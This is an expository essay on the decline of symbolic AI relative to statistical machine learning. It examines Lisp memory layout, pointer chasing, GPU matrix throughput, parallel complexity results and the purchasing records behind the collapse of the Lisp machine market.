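# Why symbolic AI declined relative to statistical machine learning, and how much computer hardware explains

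## What symbolic and statistical programs ask of a computer

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols, rules or logical statements and reasons by manipulating them. Statistical machine learning estimates numerical parameters from data. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the symbolic approach made up most of the field, and *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a 1984 account by the builders of a medical advice program, defined AI itself as dealing with "symbolic, nonalgorithmic methods of problem solving". Statistical methods replaced it in most applications during the 1990s, and neural networks, one family of statistical methods, became dominant after 2012.

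Many accounts of symbolic AI's decline relative to statistical machine learning treat computer hardware as a major cause. Symbolic researchers mostly programmed in Lisp, on machines too expensive for individuals, while neural networks came to dominate on graphics chips whose development video gamers had largely paid for. Judging how much hardware explains requires a rough idea of what each kind of program makes a computer do, which a single loan application can show.

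### One loan, two programs

Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 a year, wants to borrow 12,000, has held the present job for one year and has missed two payments on earlier debts. A (made-up) symbolic program for judging the loan might hold three rules:

1. If the loan exceeds a third of yearly income, then the burden is heavy.
2. If the applicant has held the job for under two years and has missed a payment, then the applicant's position is shaky.
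3. If the burden is heavy and the position is shaky, then the loan is risky.

In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King describe three parts of a program like this: the rules, a store of facts, and an interpreter. The interpreter compares the rules' if-sides with the facts until one matches, carries out that rule's then-side, which usually adds a fact, and starts over. On the first pass rule 1 matches, because 12,000 is 40% of 30,000. On the next pass rule 2 matches. Only then can rule 3 match, since neither of its conditions was in the store at the start. MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections, mostly ran its rules in the other direction: it started from a question, found a rule that would answer it, and looked for that rule's conditions, asking the doctor when necessary. In both directions each step depends on the result of an earlier one. Davis and King add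 that re-examining the whole store on every pass makes the program responsive to any new fact but takes more computing time.

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, gathered from specialists, to a narrow task. In 1988, American Express put one called the Authorizer's Assistant into full service to help its staff decide whether to approve credit card purchases.

The statistical program has no notion of a heavy burden or a shaky position. It turns the applicant into three numbers (loan over income, years in the job, missed payments), multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up with a constant:

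$$5 \times 0.4 \;-\; 0.4 \times 1 \;+\; 0.8 \times 2 \;-\; 2.5 \;=\; 0.7$$

A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns a score $s$ of 0.7 into a probability of default of about 67%, and the lender refuses anyone above some cutoff. The weights in this example are also made up, but a real lender would fit them to past cases. The fitting procedure starts with arbitrary weights, scores several thousand old loans whose outcomes the lender knows, measures the error in the predictions, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. Retail banks call such models scorecards. Hand notes in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment* that their predictive power decays over time, so lenders have to keep checking them. A lender can update a scorecard by fitting the weights again on newer loans, whereas the owner of an expert system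 has to find the specialist and rewrite the rules.

None of this needs remarkable hardware. In *Scope and Purpose of the Study*, Durand (1941) described the lender's job as telling applicants apart, without trying to predict the repayment record exactly. Durand applied a statistical sorting technique to loan records when no lender owned an electronic computer.

### How Lisp uses memory

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary programs. It has a modest number of powerful cores, each good at following one stream of instructions full of tests and jumps. The data sits in main memory, on separate and much slower chips, and a modern CPU could carry out hundreds of instructions in the time one item takes to arrive. This delay is the memory's latency. Its bandwidth is the amount of data it can deliver per second, and a memory with high bandwidth can still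 be slow to deliver a single item. To avoid some of this delay, designers put a cache on the processor chip, a small, fast store for recently used data and whatever lay next to it in memory.

Lisp programs make awkward use of this arrangement. McCarthy (1960), in the paper that introduced the language, built everything out of cells with two halves. The first half holds the address of an item and the second half holds the address of the next cell. The fact (LOAN SMITH 12000) might sit in memory like this:

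| Address of cell | First half points to | Second half points to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | the symbol LOAN | cell 340 |
| 340 | the symbol SMITH | cell 212 |
| 212 | the number 12000 | NIL (end of list) |

To reach the amount, the computer must read cell 100 to find that the list continues at 340, then read 340 to find that it continues at 212. It can't fetch all three at once, because the address of each later cell is stored in the one before it. Programmers call this pointer chasing. The cells may also be far apart in memory, and then the neighbouring cells that the cache brought in are of no use.

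McCarthy had good reasons for the design. Nobody can say in advance how many expressions a reasoning program will create or how long they will be, so fixed blocks of storage fit badly. With cells, two expressions can share a common part, and even one discarded cell is worth having back. Getting the cells back is the job of garbage collection. When McCarthy's program ran out of free cells, it stopped, followed every chain of addresses that the program could still reach, marked each cell on the way by making its sign negative, and then swept through memory, returning every unmarked cell to the free list. A cycle took several seconds on the IBM 704, and the initial free list held only about 15,000 cells. (McCarthy's text calls the process "reclamation"; a footnote admits that the group already said "garbage collection" and that the author had lost the nerve to print it.)

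Large programs also ran out of addresses. On the PDP-10, the machine that many AI laboratories shared in the 1970s, a cell was one 36-bit word that held two 18-bit addresses. This saved space but left only 262,144 words that a program could point to. *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*, a 1979 thesis by Tom Knight of MIT on a computer built for Lisp, describes this limit as a basic problem that better software could no longer get around. Code size mattered as well. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student history of the leading Lisp machine company by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reproduces Knight's comparison of one short function, which took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine.

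### Tags

In most languages of the time, the programmer declared a variable's type, such as integer, and the compiler chose the matching machine instruction before the program ran. A Lisp variable can hold a value of any type, so every value needs a tag, a few bits that record its type. Three Texas Instruments engineers, Matthews, Manuel and Krueger (1986), explained that Lisp uses the same add operation for every kind of number, and that an attempt to add a list to an integer is detected only when the program runs. A run-time type check reads the tag before the program acts on the value. To add two numbers, an ordinary processor must isolate both tags, compare them with the codes for numbers, jump to the right routine, strip off the tags, add, test for overflow, and tag the result.

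In 1986 Steenkiste and Hennessy, in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*, measured how much time these operations took by running eleven compiled Lisp programs on a simulator of MIPS-X, a simple Stanford processor. Adding two numbers already in the processor took 1 cycle without checks and 59 with them. The programs spent about 29% of their time on list operations, 25% on procedure calls and 22% on handling tags. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. List operations took over half the time in one program and under 8% in another. General-purpose arithmetic took only about 6% on average, though one algebra program spent a quarter of its time on it. Following pointers also caused delays. After fetching half of a cell, the processor sat idle for a cycle in three cases out of four, usually because the next instruction needed the address being fetched. The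 method counts instructions and treats every memory read as equally fast, so it leaves out cache delays.

Lisp machines were single-user computers of the late 1970s and 1980s built to remove this overhead. In the Symbolics models that Moon (1987) described, the hardware checked types in parallel with the computation, so the check took no extra time.

The machines are gone, but Python and JavaScript need tags as much as Lisp did. In *Look Before You Leap*, Watt (2026) measured how much time tags take on current processors. On an Apple M3 Max, sorting a billion shuffled values by type took about 0.5 nanoseconds per value when the tag sat in the same word as the value or its address, and 6.8 when the program had to fetch the tag from a separate object in memory. On an AMD server the figures were 0.8 and 30. The tests are deliberately artificial, and Watt warns against using them to predict the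 speed of whole programs. Still, they suggest that on ordinary chips the bit manipulation now takes little time, and that fetching the tag from memory is the slow part.

### A neural network layer

Now take the loan score and compute it several times over for the same applicant, with different weights each time. Each copy is a unit, and each unit passes its sum through a simple function $f$, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A row of such units is a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Put one applicant in each row of a table $X$ and the weights of one unit in each column of a table $W$, and the whole layer becomes a matrix multiplication, with $b$ holding the constants:

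$$H = f(XW + b)$$

With 1,000 applicants, three inputs and four units, the product $XW$ takes 12,000 multiplications. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, it takes a billion. Training requires more multiplications of the same kind to work out how each weight should change.

Within a layer, no entry of $H$ depends on any other entry. The numbers are stored side by side in arrays, so the computer can work out every address beforehand, and they all have the same type, so none needs a type tag. This work is close to ideal for a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that applies the same instruction to many data items at once. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units and very high memory bandwidth, but it lacks most of the CPU's hardware for quickly running a single stream of tests and jumps.

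The contrast is between typical programs, and both kinds have exceptions. A symbolic program can store its facts in arrays, as databases do, and some statistical methods, such as decision trees, consist mostly of tests and jumps.

Symbolic AI is an approach to programming that does not require the Lisp language. The MYCIN team chose Lisp because it let them treat rules as data and test a change without recompiling; they cared more about saving days of development than seconds of running time. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, successful AI programs existed in many languages. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, a comparison of the expert systems boom with the current one, reports that C, C++, Java and Smalltalk later replaced Lisp for rule-based processing, and that database systems such as Oracle's incorporated the technique. Symbolic programs evidently did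 not need Lisp machines either. American Express's developers had built the Authorizer's Assistant on a Symbolics Lisp machine, but by 1992 they had built a companion system, also rule-based, on Unix workstations and were running it on a mainframe.

### Two changes and three claims

The move from symbolic AI to deep learning happened in two stages, some twenty years apart. From roughly 1988 to 2005, researchers moved from symbolic to statistical methods, using ordinary CPUs. From about 2009, they moved from other statistical methods to deep neural networks (networks with many layers), using GPUs. People often describe both stages as one event, in which neural networks on GPUs beat hand-written rules. Most of the dates up to 1985 in the timeline below come from Senator and from Graylin and colleagues.

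| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop launches AI as a discipline |
| 1960 | McCarthy publishes Lisp |
| Mid-1960s | Work begins at Stanford on DENDRAL, a chemistry program and forerunner of MYCIN |
| 1974–1979 | Knight and colleagues develop the first Lisp machines at MIT |
| 1981 | Symbolics launches its first product |
| 1985 | Investment in expert systems reaches about $1 billion a year |
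| Late 1980s | The market for Lisp machines collapses |
| 1988 | IBM researchers propose machine translation from statistics of bilingual text |
| 1990s to about 2005 | Statistical methods displace hand-written rules in most language research |
| 2007 | Nvidia releases CUDA, which lets programmers run general computations on its GPUs |
| 2009 | Stanford researchers report large speed-ups from training neural networks on GPUs |
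| 2012 | A network trained on two GPUs wins the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models |

One popular claim is that symbolic AI declined because the makers of its specialised Lisp machines failed. This requires the machines to have given symbolic programs something that users could not get elsewhere afterwards. Records of projects that ended because they lacked a machine would support the claim, as would a drop in funding and papers that followed the collapse and was largest among Lisp machine users. The claim would be weaker if ordinary workstations were already running the same programs about as fast for less money, or if customers gave up because of problems that no machine could fix. Senator's history contains evidence for both sides. Expert systems proved brittle and costly to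 maintain, and general-purpose machines overtook the specialised ones at far lower cost. Both happened, but that doesn't establish that the change in hardware caused the decline.

Another claim is that neural networks won because of GPUs. This is the best-known case of what the researcher Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its other merits. The claim can only explain the change that began around 2009, because rule-based methods had already lost most of their ground by the time CUDA appeared. The best evidence would come from training the same network on the same data, once on a GPU and once on the CPUs that a laboratory of the day could afford. If training took a week on the GPU and a year on the CPUs, that would strongly support the claim. The claim would be weaker if neural networks were already winning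 on CPUs, or if more data or better training methods produced large gains on unchanged hardware. Senator credits large models, GPUs and internet-scale data together and does not try to divide the credit.

The last claim, that symbolic programs could not use GPUs, has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that existing Lisp-style programs would run badly on such chips, which the chain of cells in the loan example already makes plausible. The strong reading is that no reworked symbolic method would run well on them either. A single large speed-up on a problem that people care about would refute the strong reading, whereas failed attempts support it only to the extent that they were serious. The extra speed would also have to be useful. A theorem prover or a chess program can search further in the same time and so give better answers, but a loan adviser with three rules gives the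 same answer however fast it runs.

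## Theory: why list traversal and matrix multiplication speed up differently

Traversing a Lisp list and multiplying two matrices both consist of fetching numbers from memory and doing something simple with them, yet a new computer can make the multiplication a thousand times faster while hardly speeding up the traversal. This is partly because the multiplication does more work per byte fetched, but the larger reason is that the traversal has to wait longer before the address of its next fetch is available.

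### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program does per byte moved to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned it into an upper limit on speed. A program can't run faster than the processor can calculate, and it can't run faster than memory can supply data, so

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic rate},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{intensity})$$

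On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises and then runs flat, a shape that gives the roofline model its name. The two parts meet at the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which a program can reach the processor's full speed. Williams and colleagues count only the bytes moved between the caches and main memory, so using the cache well raises a program's intensity.

For example, an AMD Opteron system could do 17.6 billion operations and move 15 billion bytes per second. Multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros, with only the nonzero entries stored) by a vector performs at most 0.25 operations per byte moved. Memory speed therefore limits the system to 15 × 0.25, or 3.75 billion operations per second, about a fifth of what the processor could do.

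Dense matrices do far better because they reuse their numbers. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions, 2n³ operations in all. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, it moves 3n² numbers, and at 4 bytes (32 bits) per number that makes 12n² bytes. The intensity is

$$\frac{2n^3}{12n^2} = \frac{n}{6}$$

or about 683 operations per byte for n = 4096. With no reuse at all, every multiplication and addition would need two fresh numbers, or 8 bytes, and the intensity would drop to 0.25, as in the sparse case. Real programs fall in between. They cut the matrices into square blocks that fit in the cache and finish with one pair of blocks before they fetch the next. Blocks b numbers wide give roughly b/4 operations per byte.

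Current GPUs need this much reuse. According to *Nvidia's B200*, a test by the hardware website Chips and Cheese, the matrix units of the B200, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia announced in 2024, can do about 2.4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports a measured bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) from the GPU's own memory. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ridge point of about 600 operations per byte. It would be about 300 at the roughly 8 TB/s that *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) quotes from the specifications for this generation. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers has an intensity of about 1,365 operations per byte, which is above both ridge points.

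Neural networks don't always do enough operations per byte to reach a chip's peak speed. The small layer in the loan example, with 1,000 applicants, three inputs and four units, does less than one operation per byte, because nearly all the traffic is applicants' data that the program uses only a few times. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, it would do 167. A network that handles one applicant at a time uses each weight only once per read. In 16-bit numbers that is one operation per byte, which limits the B200 to less than 0.2% of its peak. High speeds depend on processing many examples together, so that the chip uses each weight many times per read from memory.

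### A list of a million cells

Suppose a program walks down a list of a million 8-byte cells, scattered over a large memory, to count them. At 100 nanoseconds per read, roughly how long a server's CPU waits for main memory, the walk takes 0.1 seconds. More bandwidth doesn't shorten it, because the program reads only one cell at a time. If the same 8 megabytes were laid out in sequence and read at 1 terabyte per second, they would arrive in 8 microseconds, 12,500 times faster.

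Those are round numbers, and measurements of recent GPUs show a wider gap. Engineers measure latency with this kind of list. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) describes a "pointer-chase" test, which reads random addresses one after another, each read starting only when the previous one has finished. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) used a test of this kind and found a main-memory latency of 656 clock cycles on Nvidia's H800 and 566 on the older A100. At 2 billion cycles per second, about the speed of the B200 in tests by Chips and Cheese, 656 cycles last about 330 ns. The B200's own latency was somewhat higher than that of earlier generations, so 330 ns is more likely too low than too high.

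Graddon and colleagues measured the bandwidths in this table. The CPU memory figure is the rate at which the GPU could read that memory over the link between the two chips, and the CPU itself may well read it faster. The CPU's latency is still the round number.

| | CPU's memory | GPU's memory |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent read | about 100 ns | about 330 ns |
| A million cells in a chain | 0.1 s | 0.33 s |
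| Bandwidth | 304 GB/s | 3,963 GB/s |
| 8 MB read in sequence | 26 microseconds | 2 microseconds |

The array is 13 times faster to read from the GPU's memory than from the CPU's, while the list is about three times slower. Caches reduce the list's slowdown only a little. An 8 MB list would fit in the B200's 126 MB second-level cache, but even a read from the nearer half of that cache takes about 150 ns, longer than the CPU takes to read from main memory.

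Intensity alone would not have predicted this. One addition per 8-byte cell is an intensity of 1/8 addition per byte, and at the B200's bandwidth the roofline would allow half a trillion cells per second. A program following a single chain processes about three million. The roofline is an upper limit, and a program approaches its sloping part only by keeping many reads under way at once. Williams and colleagues draw lower ceilings beneath the roofline for programs that do not request their data early, and a program following a single chain cannot request its data early.

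### Many chains at once

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the amount of data in flight as bandwidth times latency. To use its full bandwidth, the GPU in the table needs about 1.3 MB in flight, but a single chain keeps only 8 bytes in flight.

GPUs use threads to stay busy while they wait for memory. When one group of threads has to wait, the core switches at once to another group whose data has arrived, so it keeps working as long as some group is ready. Engineers call this hiding the latency. A B200 can keep about 300,000 threads on hand, and a matrix multiplication can easily occupy them all.

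Walking one long list occupies one thread and leaves the rest idle. A program with 40,000 separate lists could give each its own thread, but each walk would take as long as before. When Chips and Cheese split a test chain into segments for different threads, reads from the B200's main memory became no quicker. Together, though, the 40,000 walks could in principle use the memory's entire bandwidth, although much of it would be wasted because GPU memory delivers at least 32 bytes at a time and each cell has only 8. So pointer chasing doesn't by itself rule out a GPU. A theorem prover that compares one formula with 100,000 others has plenty of independent chains, while the loan interpreter has almost none because it works on one applicant with three rules.

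The threads also have to follow the same path through the program to run at full speed. Nvidia's chips run them in warps of 32, and a warp carries out one instruction at a time for all its members. If the threads take different branches of a test, the warp runs both branches in turn while the threads that didn't take the current branch sit idle, which is called warp divergence. Suppose a warp handles 32 loan applicants, and the program runs one routine of 100 instructions for those with a heavy burden and a different one, equally long, for everyone else. The warp needs 100 steps if all 32 have a heavy burden, but 200 if even one doesn't. When one applicant in ten doesn't have a heavy burden, only about 3% of warps finish in 100 steps. With 32 different routines, the warp could need 3,200 steps, each doing useful work for only one thread.

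Sorting the applicants first so that similar ones share a warp avoids most of this slowdown, but the program has to identify the relevant differences beforehand. These differences slow a CPU less because its cores can run different instructions at the same time.

A similar rule holds for memory. When the 32 threads of a warp read 32 neighbouring numbers, the chip can combine the reads into a few large transfers. If the addresses are scattered, each thread may need its own transfer. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists both warp divergence and scattered reads among the reasons logical reasoning programs use GPUs poorly.

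### Latency since 1980

The gap between latency and bandwidth was much smaller when Lisp was the main language of AI. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared memory modules from 1980 and 2000. Bandwidth had increased about 120-fold, from 13 to 1,600 MB per second, while latency had improved only about fourfold, from 225 to 52 ns. Bandwidth had also improved more than latency in processors, networks and disks. Patterson's magazine article of the same month, *Latency Lags Bandwith* (sic), gives the rule of thumb that latency improves by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at most in the time bandwidth takes to double.

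Bandwidth has improved faster than latency partly for physical reasons. Extra transistors and pins can work in parallel, which adds bandwidth, but a signal still has to cross the chip, and chips have grown. Queues keep memory busy but make each request wait longer. Patterson adds that buyers understand higher bandwidth more easily than lower latency, so manufacturers assigned their engineers to improve bandwidth. He thought manufacturers could have designed memory chips with lower latency at a higher price per megabit. To that extent, the growing advantage of programs that read arrays resulted from the industry's choices.

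GPUs have gone further in the same direction. According to Chips and Cheese, the B200 has much more bandwidth than the H100 at every cache level, yet it takes slightly longer to complete a single read from main memory.

Patterson's figures also give a rough estimate of how long a processor waited to follow one pointer. Intel's 80286 of 1982 ran at 12.5 million cycles per second, so it waited about three cycles for memory with a latency of 225 ns. The Pentium 4 of 2001 ran at 1.5 billion cycles per second and waited nearly 80 cycles, even though latency had fallen to 52 ns. These estimates count only the memory's own delay. Pointer chasing was thus a minor handicap in the early 1980s and a serious one twenty years later. This helps explain why list-based programs gained less than array programs from computers built after the 1980s, though it can hardly explain why customers gave up Lisp machines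 late in that decade.

Processor designers responded with larger caches and with prefetching, in which the hardware predicts what data the program will use next and fetches it early. By 2004, caches took up about half the area of large processor chips. A cache helps a Lisp program that repeatedly uses the same cells. Prefetching works best on data stored in sequence, so it does little for a list unless the cells happen to be in order in memory.

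### The serial part

Few programs consist entirely of work that can run in parallel, and Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a fraction p of the running time can benefit from faster hardware, and that part becomes k times faster, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose an expert system spends 90% of its time comparing rules with facts and 10% choosing rules and carrying them out one after another. If a parallel machine does the comparisons 1,000 times faster, the whole program runs 9.9 times faster. Even if the comparisons took no time, it would run only 10 times faster. A training program that spends 99.9% of its time on matrix multiplication would run 500 times faster if the machine sped up the multiplication by the same factor of 1,000.

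The law also applies to hardware that speeds up one kind of operation. The Lisp programs that Steenkiste and Hennessy measured spent about 22% of their time on type tags, so an otherwise identical machine that handled tags in no time could have run them at most 1.28 times as fast.

Training a neural network also has a serial part. Each adjustment of the weights starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a million adjustments must happen in order, just as the cells of the list must be visited in order. But each adjustment involves far more work than each step through the list. Passing 1,000 applicants through a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units takes two billion operations, nearly all independent of each other, while counting a cell takes one operation and applying a rule in the loan program takes a handful of comparisons. A symbolic program with a lot of independent work in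 each step could speed up in the same way as the network.

### Unification

The difficulties described so far come from how programs store their data and divide up their work. Complexity theory addresses whether the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so that rewriting the program could not help. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) presents the standard definition of an easily parallel problem. For a problem of size n, the number of processors may grow as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, but the running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n. Theorists call the class of such problems NC.

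Matrix multiplication belongs to this class. With n³ processors, a computer can multiply two n × n matrices by doing all the multiplications in one step, then adding the products in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. For n = 4096, the additions take 12 rounds. No computer has the 69 billion processors this would require, but the small number of rounds shows that the problem has no long chain of dependent steps.

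Unification is harder to parallelise. It takes two expressions and looks for values of their variables that make the expressions identical. To unify older(x, father(x)) with older(father(y), z), a program sets x to father(y), and only then can it work out that z must be father(father(y)). Theorem provers and the logic programming language Prolog rely on this operation. Dwork, Kanellakis and Mitchell proved in *On the Sequential Nature of Unification* (1984) that it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a single processor can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to parallelise, in the sense that a highly parallel solution to one would yield a highly parallel solution to every other problem in P. Most theorists doubt that such a solution exists, but this has not been proved. Dwork and colleagues concluded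 that "parallelism cannot significantly improve on the best sequential solutions for unification".

In the same paper, however, Dwork and colleagues found a highly parallel method for term matching, the case where only one of the two expressions contains variables. An expert system's interpreter needs only term matching to compare a rule such as "if x has missed a payment" with stored facts about Smith and Jones, because the facts contain no variables.

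Chaining the rules together can be harder to do in parallel. Greenlaw and colleagues list the satisfiability of Horn clauses, which are essentially if-then rules like those in the loan program, as P-complete. The worst case is a long chain in which every rule needs the conclusion of the one before it. But a computer with enough processors can apply all the matching rules at the same time, so an expert system that never needs a chain of more than ten rules to reach a conclusion would finish within ten rounds, however many rules it had.

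Neural networks can also be hard to run in parallel, so whether a method is statistical or symbolic doesn't determine how parallel it is. The best-known P-complete problem is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates, and a network of simple units could be as deep as any circuit. Greenlaw and colleagues also list as P-complete the problem of finding a stable state for a network of on-off units that all influence each other. In practice, neural networks run well in parallel because their designers use a small number of wide layers.

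Two years after the unification result, Vitter and Simons objected in *New Classes for Parallel Complexity* (1986) that people were drawing the wrong practical lesson from it. They gave parallel methods for four P-complete problems, including unification. On a problem with V nodes and E links between them, one processor needs time proportional to E + V, and P processors need time proportional to E/P + V log P. With 1,000 nodes and a million links, ignoring constant factors, one processor needs about a million steps, while 100 processors working in parallel finish in under 17,000, about 60 times sooner.

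With 2,000 links instead of a million, the V log P term dominates, and the parallel version is slower than the serial one. Vitter and Simons therefore claim the gain only for problems with many links per node. Each term in an ordinary expression has perhaps two or three arguments, so it is one of the less favourable cases. But a theorem prover usually has many pairs of expressions to unify, and it can give each pair to a different processor without parallelising any single unification.

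Greenlaw and colleagues are cautious about their own theory for similar reasons. It classes a method whose time grows as (log n)⁴ as highly parallel, but not one whose time grows as the square root of n, even though the square root is smaller until n reaches about 10 trillion. All these results also concern the worst case. They show that some pairs of expressions are hard to process in parallel, but not how often such pairs occur in working programs.

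### Ten more variables

Many symbolic programs spend most of their time searching. Unlike list traversal, search is easy to divide among processors, but there are far too many possibilities to check. A puzzle with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ possible answers, so each additional variable doubles the work. This growth is called combinatorial explosion.

A computer that checks a billion answers per second can try every combination of 41 true-or-false variables in an hour. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle 51, because each added variable doubles the number of combinations and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n³, so the same speedup allows matrices ten times as wide. Faster hardware therefore allowed much larger neural networks, but only slightly larger problems for exhaustive search.

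A better method can make a search feasible when faster hardware can't. In an invented example by Greenlaw and colleagues, a company must find the best of 2¹⁰⁰ designs. Trying one per microsecond would take about 10¹⁶ years, and a computer a thousand times faster would still need 10¹³. A competitor with a direct method finishes in a month. Practical search programs also rarely try every answer. They discard whole groups of answers as soon as one partial answer fails, and the number they can discard varies enormously from one problem to the next. The figure of ten variables is therefore a fair guide only to blind search, and a program that prunes well may gain much more from the same hardware.

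### Symbols without pointers

The contrast between a list and a matrix assumes that symbolic reasoning means following pointers, but explicit rules don't require it.

The three loan rules can be applied to a million applicants by storing all the incomes in one array, all the loans in a second, and the years in the job and missed payments in two more. Rule 1 then compares two arrays from beginning to end and writes one bit per applicant, 1 for a heavy burden and 0 otherwise. Rule 2 produces a second row of bits for shaky positions in the same way. Rule 3 combines the two rows with the AND operation, which an ordinary CPU applies to 64 bits at once, so 15,625 AND instructions cover a million applicants. The rules are as explicit as before, and a specialist could still read and correct them. Rule 3 still has to wait for the other two, but only once for the whole million. The program follows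 no pointers, and nothing causes its threads to diverge.

Unlike a matrix multiplication, though, it would do very little with each byte, so it would stay on the sloping part of the roofline, where speed depends on bandwidth. Going by Graddon and colleagues' measurements, a GPU would run it roughly ten times faster than a CPU, provided that the data was already in the GPU's memory. In *CogSys*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in programs that represent symbols as long vectors of numbers. Because these programs don't have to follow pointers, two typical vector operations could use 78% and 91% of a GPU's memory bandwidth, but they used only 2 to 3% of its arithmetic capacity.

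Arrays also suit some kinds of symbolic work much better than others. They work well for a million loan applications, which all have the same structure, but less well for the formulas in an algebra program or a theorem prover, which vary in structure and grow and change as the program runs. McCarthy chose linked cells for this reason. A programmer can number all the parts of a formula, store them in one large array, and let each part refer to its arguments by number. But the program still has to wait for each number before it knows where in the array to look next, and that takes just as long as waiting for an address.

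## Purchasing and funding records: who paid for the machines

Slow memory was still a fairly minor problem when customers gave up Lisp machines in the late 1980s, so the main reason must have been something else. Purchase orders, company accounts and government budgets are the best evidence of who had been buying the machines and what they chose instead.

### From shared computers to Lisp machines

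In the 1970s AI research depended on computers too costly for individuals, which laboratories, companies or governments bought. Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, writes in the essay *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* that fifteen researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory shared a computer with a 1 MHz processor and 2 megabytes of memory. David Moon, another founder, told Graylin and colleagues that the system cost something like a million dollars. Memory was a good part of that. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives a price of one to two cents per bit, or $84,000 to $168,000 per megabyte.

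The usual machine was the PDP-10, which had an 18-bit address limit and slowed down as more people logged on. Moon recalls in *Symbolics Architecture* that anyone with a large program had to run it in off-peak hours, and that this was one of the original reasons for giving each researcher a separate computer.

Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt had a prototype Lisp machine at MIT by 1974. Their group built half a dozen of the second version, the CADR (named after a Lisp command), and later about 25 more. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. By 1980 Xerox, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were also asking for machines, but MIT did not want to become a manufacturer.

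Greenblatt proposed a company without outside investors. Most of the group thought this unrealistic for a computer manufacturer, so they founded Symbolics with venture capital, while Greenblatt started Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). LMI built its machines by hand and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI that year but grew tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, so it licensed the design and brought out its own machine, the Explorer. Xerox developed and sold its own cheaper models. The market shares in this table come from Phillips, who puts total sales in 1986 at $200 million.

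| Maker | Share in 1986 | Prices | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | About $140,000 at first, $36,000 to $125,000 in 1988 | Bankrupt in 1993 |
| LMI | 13% | About $100,000 in its first year | Bankrupt in 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | Lower than Symbolics | Dropped the Explorer in 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985 | Closed its AI spin-off in 1989 |

Harvey Newquist, who edited an industry newsletter, estimated there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world by 1988 and suggested this might exceed the number of experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls the comparison hyperbole. Even so, 7,000 was a small number of machines over which to spread the cost of designing several different computers.

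### What DARPA bought

DARPA had supplied most of the money for American AI research since the 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In October 1983, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* set out a plan to develop new computing technology and apply it to military problems. Roland and Shiman, in their history of the programme, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002), report that they never found a proper account of its money. A freedom of information request eventually produced two undated documents with figures that add up to $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven years, but it is unclear from them whether DARPA had spent this sum or only committed it.

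A small part of the programme bought computers for researchers. Ronald Ohlander, who managed this for DARPA, had a research institute in California test the machines and negotiate discounts. In early 1984 the institute had few alternatives to Symbolics. The LMI machine it tested was a prototype running at half speed with a broken cache, Xerox declined to supply a machine for testing, and Texas Instruments was far from production. In March DARPA therefore approved 30 Symbolics 3600s for $2,759,325, or about $92,000 each. The institute had proposed buying them at about 35% off, which implies a list price of about $141,000, in agreement with Phillips's figure.

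By the end of 1985 the programme had spent more than $8 million. Roland's totals by maker are 83 machines from Symbolics, ten from Texas Instruments, five from Xerox and one from LMI, which had refused to offer a large discount. Then the orders changed. In February 1986 the programme bought 23 workstations from Sun Microsystems, and by June it had 45 on order and had almost stopped buying Lisp machines. A workstation was a general-purpose computer for one user, usually running the Unix operating system. Even after the discounts, Lisp machines cost three to four times as much. (Roland's example of a workstation is the Sun Sparc, but Sun did not release that model until 1987, so the researchers must have been ordering earlier ones.)

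These orders are strong evidence that workstations displaced Lisp machines, because the buyers were still interested in Lisp. DARPA let researchers choose their equipment, within limits set for each project, and required every machine it bought under the programme to offer Common Lisp, the new standard version of the language. The researchers chose cheaper computers that could run Lisp and much other software.

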